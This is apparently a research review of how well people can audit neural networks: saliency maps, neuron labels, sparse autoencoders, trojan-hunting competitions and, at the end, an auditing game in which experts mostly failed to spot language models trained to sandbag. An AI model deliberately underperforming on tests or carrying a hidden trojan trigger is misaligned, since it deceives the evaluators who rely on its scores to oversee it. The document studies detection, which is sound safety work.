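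Zhou and colleagues tested whether rules drawn from the relevance scores in one review held in many others. In the first review, the word "memorable" had a relevance of 0.48 and the word "for" had almost none, which might suggest that strongly positive words matter a great deal and filler words do not. In the other reviews, words more positive than "memorable" had a relevance of at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time. To be right about 90% of the time, the rule had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which made it almost uninformative. The rule that filler words have a relevance close to zero held 64% of the time.

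Looking at more examples helps, but it takes time, and Zhou and colleagues consider even 30 explanations cumbersome to inspect by hand. Choosing the examples well also helps and takes less time. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that picks a small set of decisions whose explanations cover as many important features as possible without repeating each other. Crowdworkers who saw this set were better at choosing the sounder of two newsgroup classifiers than those who saw random examples.

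#### Maps that look sensible whatever the model does

Some maps depend little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the classifier has learned about labels, so a useful map should change a lot. Maps from several popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed when the upper layers were random. Such a map can trace the outline of a dog, much as a simple edge detector would, and a person may take this as evidence that the model recognises dogs.

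Lapuschkin and colleagues used a closely related method for their game-playing networks, so it matters that they also watched the games. Their test with the Ferrari similarly supports the horse result, because it does not depend on any map.

Maps can also look alike but differ in detail. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that two networks produced for small pictures of clothing. One network was trained on clothing and the other on general photographs. With one method, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.87, but their rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily conclude that the networks used the same evidence.

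The maps can also produce false alarms. In the X-ray tests, maps of a sound model that ignored the hospital tag scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on it. A bright tag on a map is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't establish that the model relies on the tag.

After looking at a map, an auditor can change the image and see whether the label changes. To confirm that their planted faults worked, Adebayo and colleagues added the suspected signal to images that the model had given other labels, and counted how often it switched to the label that went with the signal. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. This test gives a much clearer answer than a map, but an auditor can run it only after someone has suggested a signal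 to add.

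## Can people tell what the units inside a network respond to?

A saliency map can mark a region of an image without showing which property of that region matters. Examining the units inside a network might reveal the property, because some units respond to one recognisable property, such as a striped texture or a spelling mistake. If an auditor knew what every unit responded to, they could look for one that detects watermarks without first coming across a photograph that revealed the problem.

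### How a person examines a unit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program runs the network on a large collection of inputs and records how strongly the unit responds to each.
2. A person looks at the inputs that activate the unit most.
3. The person writes a short description, or label, of what these inputs have in common.
4. The person uses the label to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs, and compares the predictions with its actual responses.

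The last step matters because a label can sound plausible and still be wrong. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model. The texts that activated it included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. An AI model proposed several labels, and a program scored each by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. A label about stability, reliability and quality scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86. The texts had little in common except these letters, as in "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito".

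For an image network, the person can also look at a feature visualisation. To make one, a computer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the unit's activity:

new image = old image + step size × ∂a/∂x

Here a is the unit's activity and x is the image. The basic method produces noisy pictures, so researchers add rules that favour clearer ones, for example by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps. These rules make it hard to know how much of an appealing picture comes from the network. Researchers have also used such pictures to look for trojans, whose triggers may not appear in any of the researchers' photographs.

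### Photographs helped more than generated pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from these pictures. The experiment used GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 6.8 million weights. Participants saw reference images for one unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. One photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible. Random guesses would be right half the time.

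If a person recognises the pattern in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, with half the guesses correct, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. The last column of the table gives the value of k calculated from each accuracy.

| Reference images | Correct choices | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | 82% | 64% |
| Nine photographs | 92% | 84% |
| One feature visualisation | 65% | 30% |
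| One photograph | 73% | 46% |

Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline for the generated pictures. People who saw photographs were more accurate and more confident than those who saw generated pictures, and they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because the two new images were also photographs.

People familiar with neural networks did no better than lay people, which suggests an auditor could hire less specialised staff for this kind of work. But the study had only 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in the other, so it could have missed a small difference.

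### Larger networks were no easier to understand

Researchers had some reason to hope that units would become easier to interpret as networks grew, because a larger network has more units and each one might respond to only one kind of thing. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image classifiers. The largest had 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers did the same two-choice task for 767 units and gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

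With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The researchers found no practically relevant difference between the networks, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every network. Larger networks therefore had more units to examine, and each unit was about as hard to understand as one in a smaller network.

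The 80% figure also depends on using the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs that activated a unit more strongly than 99% of images do, but were not the most extreme. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as references and came close to chance when they had feature visualisations. Units that people understood well in the easier test were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one. People had learned which images activate a unit most strongly, but this told them much less about how it responds to other images.

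### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation is superposition. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, superposition means that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, or pattern of activity across neurons. A toy network with two neurons could represent three properties like this:

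| Property of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 1 | 0 |
| About algebra | 0 | 1 |
| In French | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A person who examined neuron A would find texts about dogs mixed with French texts on any subject, and no short label would fit both. The network can still separate the two, because French activates both neurons and dogs activate only neuron A. An English text about dogs and algebra would also activate both neurons and be mistaken for French, but such texts are so rare that the error matters little.

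A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate properties. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of units, while keeping few of them active at once. If x is the activity in one layer, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

where f lists the activity of the new units, x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

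‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises active units, and λ sets how strongly.

In the toy network, a French text produces the activity (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with one unit for each property could rebuild this activity from the dog and algebra units, each at 0.7, with a penalty of 1.4λ. It could also use the French unit alone, at 1, with a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the French unit, and a person who examined that unit would find that it responds only to French texts.

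Real autoencoders are much larger. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied one that turns 3,584 numbers from a layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, into 16,384 units. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined autoencoders in which fewer than 60 units were active at a time. Labels predicted the activity of these units significantly better than that of ordinary neurons.

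The units still do not correspond neatly to concepts. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of units that divide a concept arbitrarily. For instance, each may respond to a different random-looking subset of mathematical terms. Each unit looks sensible alone, so someone who examines units one at a time will not notice the problem. Other units respond to texts that share no visible pattern. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) criticises Anthropic for acknowledging that such units are sharply distinct from human concepts while relying on the two to match.

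### What it costs to label every unit

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Labelling them all at five minutes each would take 25,600 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. The table applies the same assumption to sparse autoencoders, with pay of $40 an hour.

| Units to label | Number | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 1,370 | $55,000 |
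| Neurons of GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 25,600 | $1.0 million |
| Autoencoders for a small GPT-2 model | 1.5 million | 125,000 | $5.0 million |
| A very large autoencoder | 30 million | 2.5 million | $100 million |

Five minutes is a reasonable guess. The person who labelled neurons for Choi and colleagues took 3.6 minutes per neuron, including testing and revising the label. At that speed, every figure in the table would fall by 28%, but the work in the last row would still be far from feasible.

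Testing whether people understand the units costs about as much as labelling them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their two-choice test would cost around $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, or $3.60 a unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a method that cuts the cost of having crowdworkers check labels about 40-fold. A program chooses the most informative images to show the crowdworkers, and a statistical model combines their ratings to allow for mistakes. Crowdworkers may still prefer simple labels to correct ones that require specialist knowledge.

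Models write labels for far less. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million units, so 30 million would cost $6,000. Checking the labels cost about 30 times as much, at $5,880 per million units, when a model read 100 texts for each unit and used the label to predict which ones would activate it.

### Labels written by people and by models

The low price is useful only if the labels are good. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt at automated labelling, using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method. GPT-4 read the 20 texts that activated a neuron most and wrote a label. A second copy, given only the label, predicted the neuron's activity on other texts. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and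 actual activity.

Most labels scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's highest-confidence labels.

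By October 2024, models could match a human expert on this kind of score. Choi and colleagues had an expert label 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the labels with those from a version of GPT-4o mini they had trained for the task. The model's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The model's labels scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The comparison favoured the model in two ways. The model wrote 25 labels for each neuron and kept the best, while the expert tried about three. The program that scored the labels had also been trained on labels from a similar model. When a program without that training scored them, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34, and the model won on 65 neurons. But the expert was the best of four people who had tried the task, and could see the scores while revising.

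Cost differed much more than quality. Choi and colleagues labelled the positive and negative responses of all 458,752 neurons for about $21,000. People working at the expert's speed would need 55,000 hours, which would cost $2.2 million at $40 an hour.

Another 2024 study, by Paulo and colleagues, also found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a human's. Earlier work on the same project, by the research group EleutherAI, compared models that labelled 350 units with one person who labelled 35.

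#### High scores for labels that are too broad

These scores can be high even when a label is too broad. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that responds to "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the broader label "the word 'stop'" still scored well. Suppose a collection contains 100 texts with the word "stop" and the neuron responds to ten of them. The label correctly predicts those ten responses but also predicts 90 that do not occur. A test that mixes the ten texts with random ones will rarely include any of the other 90, so the label will look almost perfect.

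*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their units become more specific. People can make the same mistake if they look only at a unit's strongest examples.

To check labels directly, Paulo and colleagues had people judge how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. The rank correlation between automatic scores and these ratings ranged from 0.32 for the worst score to 0.69 for the best. An automatic score can therefore help sort good labels from bad, but it cannot replace human judgment of any one label.

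#### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies more often test whether a model can replace the people who check labels, and the results vary with the task. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted the activity of 30 units, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance when units are usually inactive, and the resulting scores had a lower correlation of 0.74.

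In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether an AI agent's descriptions of 40 units were plausible, without seeing the automatic score. They agreed on 92.5% of the units (kappa 0.83), and the automatic score matched each researcher's judgments about as often.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. A large language model and three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate units was valid. The psychologists judged the units separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

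| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: valid | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model: not valid | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model accepted 75% of the units that the psychologists accepted, but they judged only 36% of the units it accepted to be valid. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is 0.31. The researchers therefore kept the model as a first filter and had a psychologist check its selections.

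Human labels are not always a reliable standard either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations of parts of six language-model computations with those published by experts. One part was an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Experts had called it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent's own results are also somewhat weaker evidence of its ability, because the model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

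Some disagreements about what a neuron responds to have no right answer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many neurons have no single correct label, because they respond to several things or to a graphical pattern that words do not capture. Large human studies might show how often this happens, but the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related ones.

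Kim and colleagues' tool is meant to bring people back into the process without making them read everything. It shows a person example texts for a unit, labels from three models and each label's scores. The person decides whether the labels are right and, if not, what went wrong. For example, the models may have missed a shared word ending or topic, or the unit may have no coherent pattern. A program learns from these verdicts and applies them to similar units. Three experts used the tool on the 16,384 units of the Gemma autoencoder. The method saves a lot of reading, but the program can also spread one person's mistake across many units.

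### Why correct labels would still not be an audit

Even if every unit had a label that correctly described its usual behaviour, an auditor could miss a fault, because labels come from a limited sample of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a unit's strongest examples were less accurate for weaker responses, and Choi and colleagues sometimes saw behaviour that depended on such responses.

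A unit may also have no examples. In one of the Gemma autoencoders, about 15% of the units never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words and word fragments). The share fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A unit that responded only to a trojan's trigger could be among the remaining 1%, and the person or model writing the labels would have nothing to describe.

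Most labels also describe what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the output. EleutherAI examined a unit in a small language model that became active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, and that made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. That effect would matter to an auditor looking for demographic shortcuts, but a label based only on what activated the unit would look harmless. The labelling model's output included the effect only when its input also listed the words that the unit promoted.

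Behaviour usually comes from many units working together. In Haklay and colleagues' comparison, one computation, which tracks what is in each box, involves 64 attention heads. Labels for single units do not show which combinations matter, and there are too many combinations to check one by one, since the 16,384 units of a single Gemma layer form 134 million pairs.

Researchers can instead trace which units contributed to a particular output. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding such a trace took a person a few hours for a prompt of tens of words, and that its method captured a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours each, understanding traces for the 42,800 outputs in the earlier sampling example would take about 128,000 hours, compared with 1,430 hours to read the outputs.

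Even if every unit had a label, reading 30 million labels at five seconds each would take one person about 42,000 hours. An auditor would instead have to search the labels, which requires some idea of what to look for, or have an AI investigator agent search them. Searching works better when a failure is already known. Choi and colleagues built an interface that finds the labelled neurons most involved in a given answer, and report that its users traced known failures of Llama 3.1 8B to spurious correlations that nobody had identified before.

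## Can people find a planted trojan from computer-made images?

An auditor can look for a trojan without having seen the network fail and without any photographs that contain the trojan's trigger. A computer generates pictures that make the network more likely to give a chosen label, such as "cicada". If a trojan produces that label, the pictures may resemble its trigger closely enough for a person to recognise it.

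Casper and colleagues tested this on the classifier with the emoji and fork trojans. Their experiment is the clearest measurement of human inspection on known faults, because 1,000 people took part and every question had a correct answer.

### Twelve trojans in one classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used design, and assigned photographs to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers planted 12 trojans by training it further on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled.

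| Type | What sets it off | Triggers | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in the style of another picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | An object that happens to be in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

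Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the rest only on photographs of one kind of thing. For example, the researchers trained the classifier to label a wallet as an orangutan when the green star was present, but to ignore the star in photographs of anything else. They consider the natural-object trojans the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns similar associations, such as between forks and food.

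### How a computer builds the pictures

The researchers compared nine methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. The most successful one uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture:

1. The generator makes a small picture.
2. A program pastes the picture into ordinary photographs and runs the classifier on them.
3. The program adjusts the generator's numbers so that the chosen label becomes more likely, and repeats the process many times.
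4. After making 100 pictures in this way, it keeps the ten that work best.

In simplified form, the program looks for the numbers z that maximise

average of log P(chosen label | photograph with G(z) pasted in)

where G(z) is the generator's picture and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the label.

One of the new methods retrains the generator, which can then produce many different pictures quickly. The other, SNAFUE, starts with generated pictures and searches 265,457 real images for those the classifier treats most like them. An older method, the adversarial patch, adjusts the pixels of a patch directly. TABOR also reconstructs a trigger from pixels, but its inventors had used it mainly for triggers of a few pixels.

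The remaining four are versions of feature visualisation. Two depict the output neuron for the label, and two depict ten inner neurons that strongly affect it. In each pair, one version builds the picture from waves (Fourier) and the other draws it with a small network (CPPN).

### What people recognised

For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures reminded them of. The wrong options were moderately similar to the right one, so for the donut they included a muffin, a croissant and a cupcake. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published scores by type of trojan.

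| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
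| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The difference between the best single method (47%) and all nine together (49%) was not statistically significant. Both figures are averages, and results varied widely between triggers. With the image generator, 99% of people recognised the sandwich and 98% the fork, but only 1% recognised the jaguar style. The retrained generator works in much the same way, yet only 1% of people recognised the fork from its pictures. Casper and colleagues could not easily predict which method would work on which trojan, and recommend using several methods.

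Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons also show features unrelated to it.

#### Correcting for guesses

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Assuming, as in the two-choice test of units, that everyone who did not recognise the trigger picked at random, the share k who did recognise it is

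k = (share correct − 0.125) / 0.875

For all nine methods together, k is (0.49 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 42%. By trojan type, k is 78% for natural objects, 52% for patches and −6% for styles.

A negative share of people is impossible, so the assumption of random guessing must be wrong for at least some questions. Pictures that fail to show the trigger can still look more like one option than another. People then do worse than chance if that option is wrong, and seem to have recognised the trigger if it is right. TABOR scored 45% on the jellybean style, although its pictures were essentially noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that, for some of the style trojans, the noise looked more like the right option than the alternatives. The figure of 42% is therefore a rough estimate.

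The average also depends on the mix of trojans. Without the four style trojans, people who saw all the pictures would have averaged about 70% before any correction.

### Saliency maps on the same trojans

Casper and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps would reveal a trojan to an auditor who already had images containing the trigger. No people took part, and a program measured how closely each map matched the true position of a patch pasted into 100 photographs. The researchers compared 16 saliency methods with an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph and ignores the classifier. They repeated the test on a second network with the same patch trojans.

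Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did modestly better on average. This is a poor result for methods that are supposed to reveal what a particular classifier relies on.

The scoring may have been too strict for some maps. If the classifier recognised the emoji by its eyes, a map that marked only the eyes would be accurate but score poorly against the whole patch. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2021) also found that six of seven explanation methods, tested on 36 models with trojans, failed to highlight the trigger regions completely.

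An auditor who has an image that contains the trigger may not need a map to notice the fault, because the classifier gives the image an obviously wrong label. The map could still help by showing which part of the image caused the mistake.

### A competition to beat the record

Casper and other researchers then invited outside teams to do better, in a competition attached to SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and offered $4,000 for a new method that beat 49%. Each team submitted ten pictures or captions for every trojan, and the organisers again surveyed 100 people. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries.

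Yun and colleagues set a record with an improved version of the retrained generator. They penalised pictures that resembled the output label instead of the trigger, and compared the classifier's mistakes with those of a clean one. MIT CSAIL's official results page, *Challenges and Prizes*, lists no later record.

The team in second place had a program reconstruct a trigger, describe it in words and use the description to redraw it more realistically. The captions that Moore and Shriver published for this method show how it failed on styles. It correctly described the clownfish patch as a clownfish in water, but it described the jaguar style as a dog standing in grass. The jaguar trojan makes the classifier output "vizsla", a breed of dog, so the method had probably reconstructed that label instead of the trigger.

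The organisers concluded that people could find patch and natural-object trojans with the available tools, but that style trojans "remain elusive". The tools may be unable to depict styles, or the styles may be too hard for crowdworkers to recognise. The organisers also wrote that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still challenging.

The style trojans worked at least 82% of the time, so weak learning cannot explain why people failed to find them. The natural-object trojans worked less than half the time, yet people found them most easily. Most of the methods make one compact image to paste into a photograph, which suits an object such as a fork better than a texture that covers the whole photograph. The survey format may also have contributed, because the answer options were words for natural objects but images for patches and styles.

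#### Four secret trojans

The classifier also contained four trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Teams knew which labels these trojans produced and that the triggers were natural objects, but they had no list of options. They could use any method and make one guess per trojan. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

Two of the five teams identified all four trojans, two identified three and one identified one. Together they got 15 of 20 right, or 75%. This is close to the crowdworkers' 81% on other natural-object trojans with all nine sets of pictures, although the teams had to think of the answer themselves. Their expertise, up to six months of work and freedom to test ideas on the classifier may have made up for the harder task. The results cover only successful entries, so they may leave out teams that found nothing.

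Both teams that found all four used a clean classifier for comparison. One was Angus Nicolson, who worked alone and used no pictures. Nicolson's program ranked words by how much more strongly their concepts affected the trojaned classifier than the clean one. An auditor may not have a clean version of a new model, but an expert could sort through the words by hand instead.

### Can visualisations show that a model is abnormal?

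In the survey and the competition, everyone knew that the classifier had trojans, but an auditor first has to find out whether anything is wrong. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualisations could help with this, using 24 abnormal models and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training.

They tested four kinds of saliency map and one kind of feature visualisation, which shows what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph. For each photograph, they calculated

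anomaly score = average distance from the suspect model's picture to the normal models' pictures / average distance between the normal models' pictures

A score near 1 means the suspect model's picture differs from the others about as much as they differ from each other. A method detected an abnormal model if that model's average score over 50 photographs was higher than every normal model's.

| What was abnormal | Models | Detected by the worst method | Detected by the best method |
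|---|---|---|---|
| Training that usually lowered accuracy noticeably | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Trojan | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Spurious correlation with a number in the corner | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One kind of object missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All five methods detected at least nine of the ten models in the first row, but an ordinary accuracy test would have raised suspicion about most of these. No method detected more than seven of the other 14 models. The feature visualisation detected every trojan but only one of the four spurious correlations. Integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods, detected all four spurious correlations but only one trojan.

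The researchers then tested whether the anomaly score could pick out the photographs on which a model behaved abnormally. For trojans, the saliency maps gave a photograph with the trigger a higher score than an ordinary one at least 94% of the time. For missing kinds of object, most results were close to chance. Even the good results depended on already having photographs with the trigger.

A program made these comparisons using a measure of distance that tends to agree with human judgments of similarity. A person might notice a small but revealing detail that barely changes the distance, so the study does not measure how well people would detect abnormal models. But it does show that many abnormal models produce pictures much like those of normal models, which would make it difficult for a person to tell them apart.

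Denain and Steinhardt made the task easy on purpose. Their normal models differed only in random numbers, while real models also differ in design. Half of their trojans came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues altered 1 in 3,000 images for each of their patch trojans. Failing such an easy test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method would work in harder cases.

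### How closely the benchmark resembles an audit

The multiple-choice survey was easier than a real search because participants had only eight triggers to consider and the methods were given information about the trojan in advance. This information included the label to investigate and, for trojans that worked on only one kind of photograph, which kind.

Without these hints, an auditor would have to examine pictures for all 1,000 labels. At 30 seconds for each label's ten pictures, this would take about eight hours per method. To find trojans like the green star, the auditor would also have to consider every pair of a true label and a wrong one. Examining all 999,000 pairs would take about 8,300 hours and cost $333,000 at $40 an hour.

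The survey also did not measure false alarms, because every set of pictures came from a label with a trojan. Suppose an inspector recognised half of the 16 trojans and wrongly reported a trojan for 10% of the other 984 labels. Only eight of the inspector's 106 reports would be correct. Automatic searches of this kind are known to raise false alarms. Mirzaei (2025) explains in *DISTIL* that they can treat a meaningless pattern as a real trigger because it happens to fool the network, and so report a trojan in a clean model.

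In other ways the survey was harder than an audit, because participants were not experts and could not test their guesses. An auditor with access to the classifier could paste each of the eight options into some photographs and see which one changed the label. That test would probably identify most patch triggers without any computer-made pictures. The survey therefore measures how clearly the pictures show a trigger, and an auditor with more expertise or access to the classifier could identify more triggers from the same pictures.

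Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be easier to find than ordinary faults, that 12 trojans is a small sample, and that a poor score is not necessarily strong evidence against a tool. Stephen Casper told the interview podcast AXRP in 2023 that many researchers value such tools more for basic discoveries about networks than for finding bugs.

### Faults that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that tools for interpreting networks had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They blamed this partly on tools that study a network using only an existing dataset, because such tools cannot show how the network responds to anything the dataset lacks.

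Some counterexamples already existed. In 2019, Carter and colleagues used feature visualisations to work out that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale could make a classifier label it as a great white shark. The competition report cites six studies that used such tools to find new combinations of features that make image networks misclassify images.

Casper and colleagues' own method, SNAFUE, found many more pasted images that could fool an ordinary classifier with no planted trojans. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the classifier label it a carton, and pasting in a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle a tricycle. The researchers tried 5,000 pairs of labels that the classifier easily confused. For 963 of them, the best pasted image caused the intended mistake at least half the time.

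Mistakes between unrelated labels were much rarer. The researchers chose 100 pairs, each with a clothing item and a traffic-related object, because a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could cause an accident. Only one of the 1,000 images that SNAFUE selected caused the intended mistake at least half the time.

SNAFUE finds the images automatically, but a person still has to work out what they have in common, which is sometimes unclear. One set made the classifier mistake one breed of brown dog for another. Several of the images showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these caused the mistake.

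These faults are real in that nobody planted them, but the researchers produced them by pasting images together, and it is uncertain how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) addresses a more practical problem by applying Nicolson's word-based method to a network trained on chest X-rays. Its early results suggest that the method can help people debug such models. Because the method needs only words, a user can test a new suspicion without first collecting and labelling X-rays that show it.

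## How do expert teams fare when they audit a whole language model?

The crowdworkers who looked for trojans in computer-made pictures could not run the network themselves. A professional auditor can question a language model, run experiments on it and examine its internal activity, and may have weeks to do so. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, published an auditing game in which experts had to work out which of five language models were sandbagging. The experts got most of them wrong.

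### The rules of the game

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. It trained some of the models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on at least one test and left the others harmless. A blue team then received the models, their scores and the test transcripts. For each model, the blue team had to estimate the probability of sandbagging, both overall and on each test. The paper also describes the blue team as three or four people, but lists five members for the final game.

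The blue team could examine every weight in the five models and compare them with a smaller model it knew was harmless. The team was not allowed to compare the five models with each other or try to work out which public models they came from, because a real auditor might have only one model to examine.

To win, the team had to do three things:

1. Give every sandbagging model an overall credence of at least 90%.
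2. Give every harmless model an overall credence of at most 50%.
3. Support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The teams played a practice game and then a final game in two phases. The blue team had 40 person-hours for the practice game, 160 for the first phase of the final and 80 for the second, in which it could also train the models. These limits did not include work on methods done before the models arrived. The final allowed 240 person-hours in total, or 48 per model. At $40 an hour, it would cost $9,600, though specialists charge more.

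### What the blue team concluded

In the practice game, the red team made only a token effort to fool the blue team. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless ones. It did much worse in the final.

| Model | Truth | Credence after phase one | Credence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
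| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was right about only one of the five models, Oak. It flagged all three harmless models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even the verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team was 75% sure that Oak was sandbagging on a computer-security exercise, which was correct, but it was 92% sure of the same on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging. Across all five models, the team was at least 75% sure of sandbagging in seven combinations of model and test, and it was right only about Oak on the computer-security exercise.

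In the second phase, the team recognised Cedar and became less suspicious of Maple, but changed its mind about Oak. It finished with two of five correct.

The percentages don't reliably show how sure the team was. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated them to meet the thresholds for winning. Maple counts as a correct answer because 49% is just below the limit, but the team seems to have been close to undecided.

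### Why harmless models looked suspicious

The blue team read a random selection of transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to summarise and compare others. It looked for mistakes that seemed too strange or inconsistent to be genuine. This approach had worked in the practice game, where a sandbagging model sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. In the final, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

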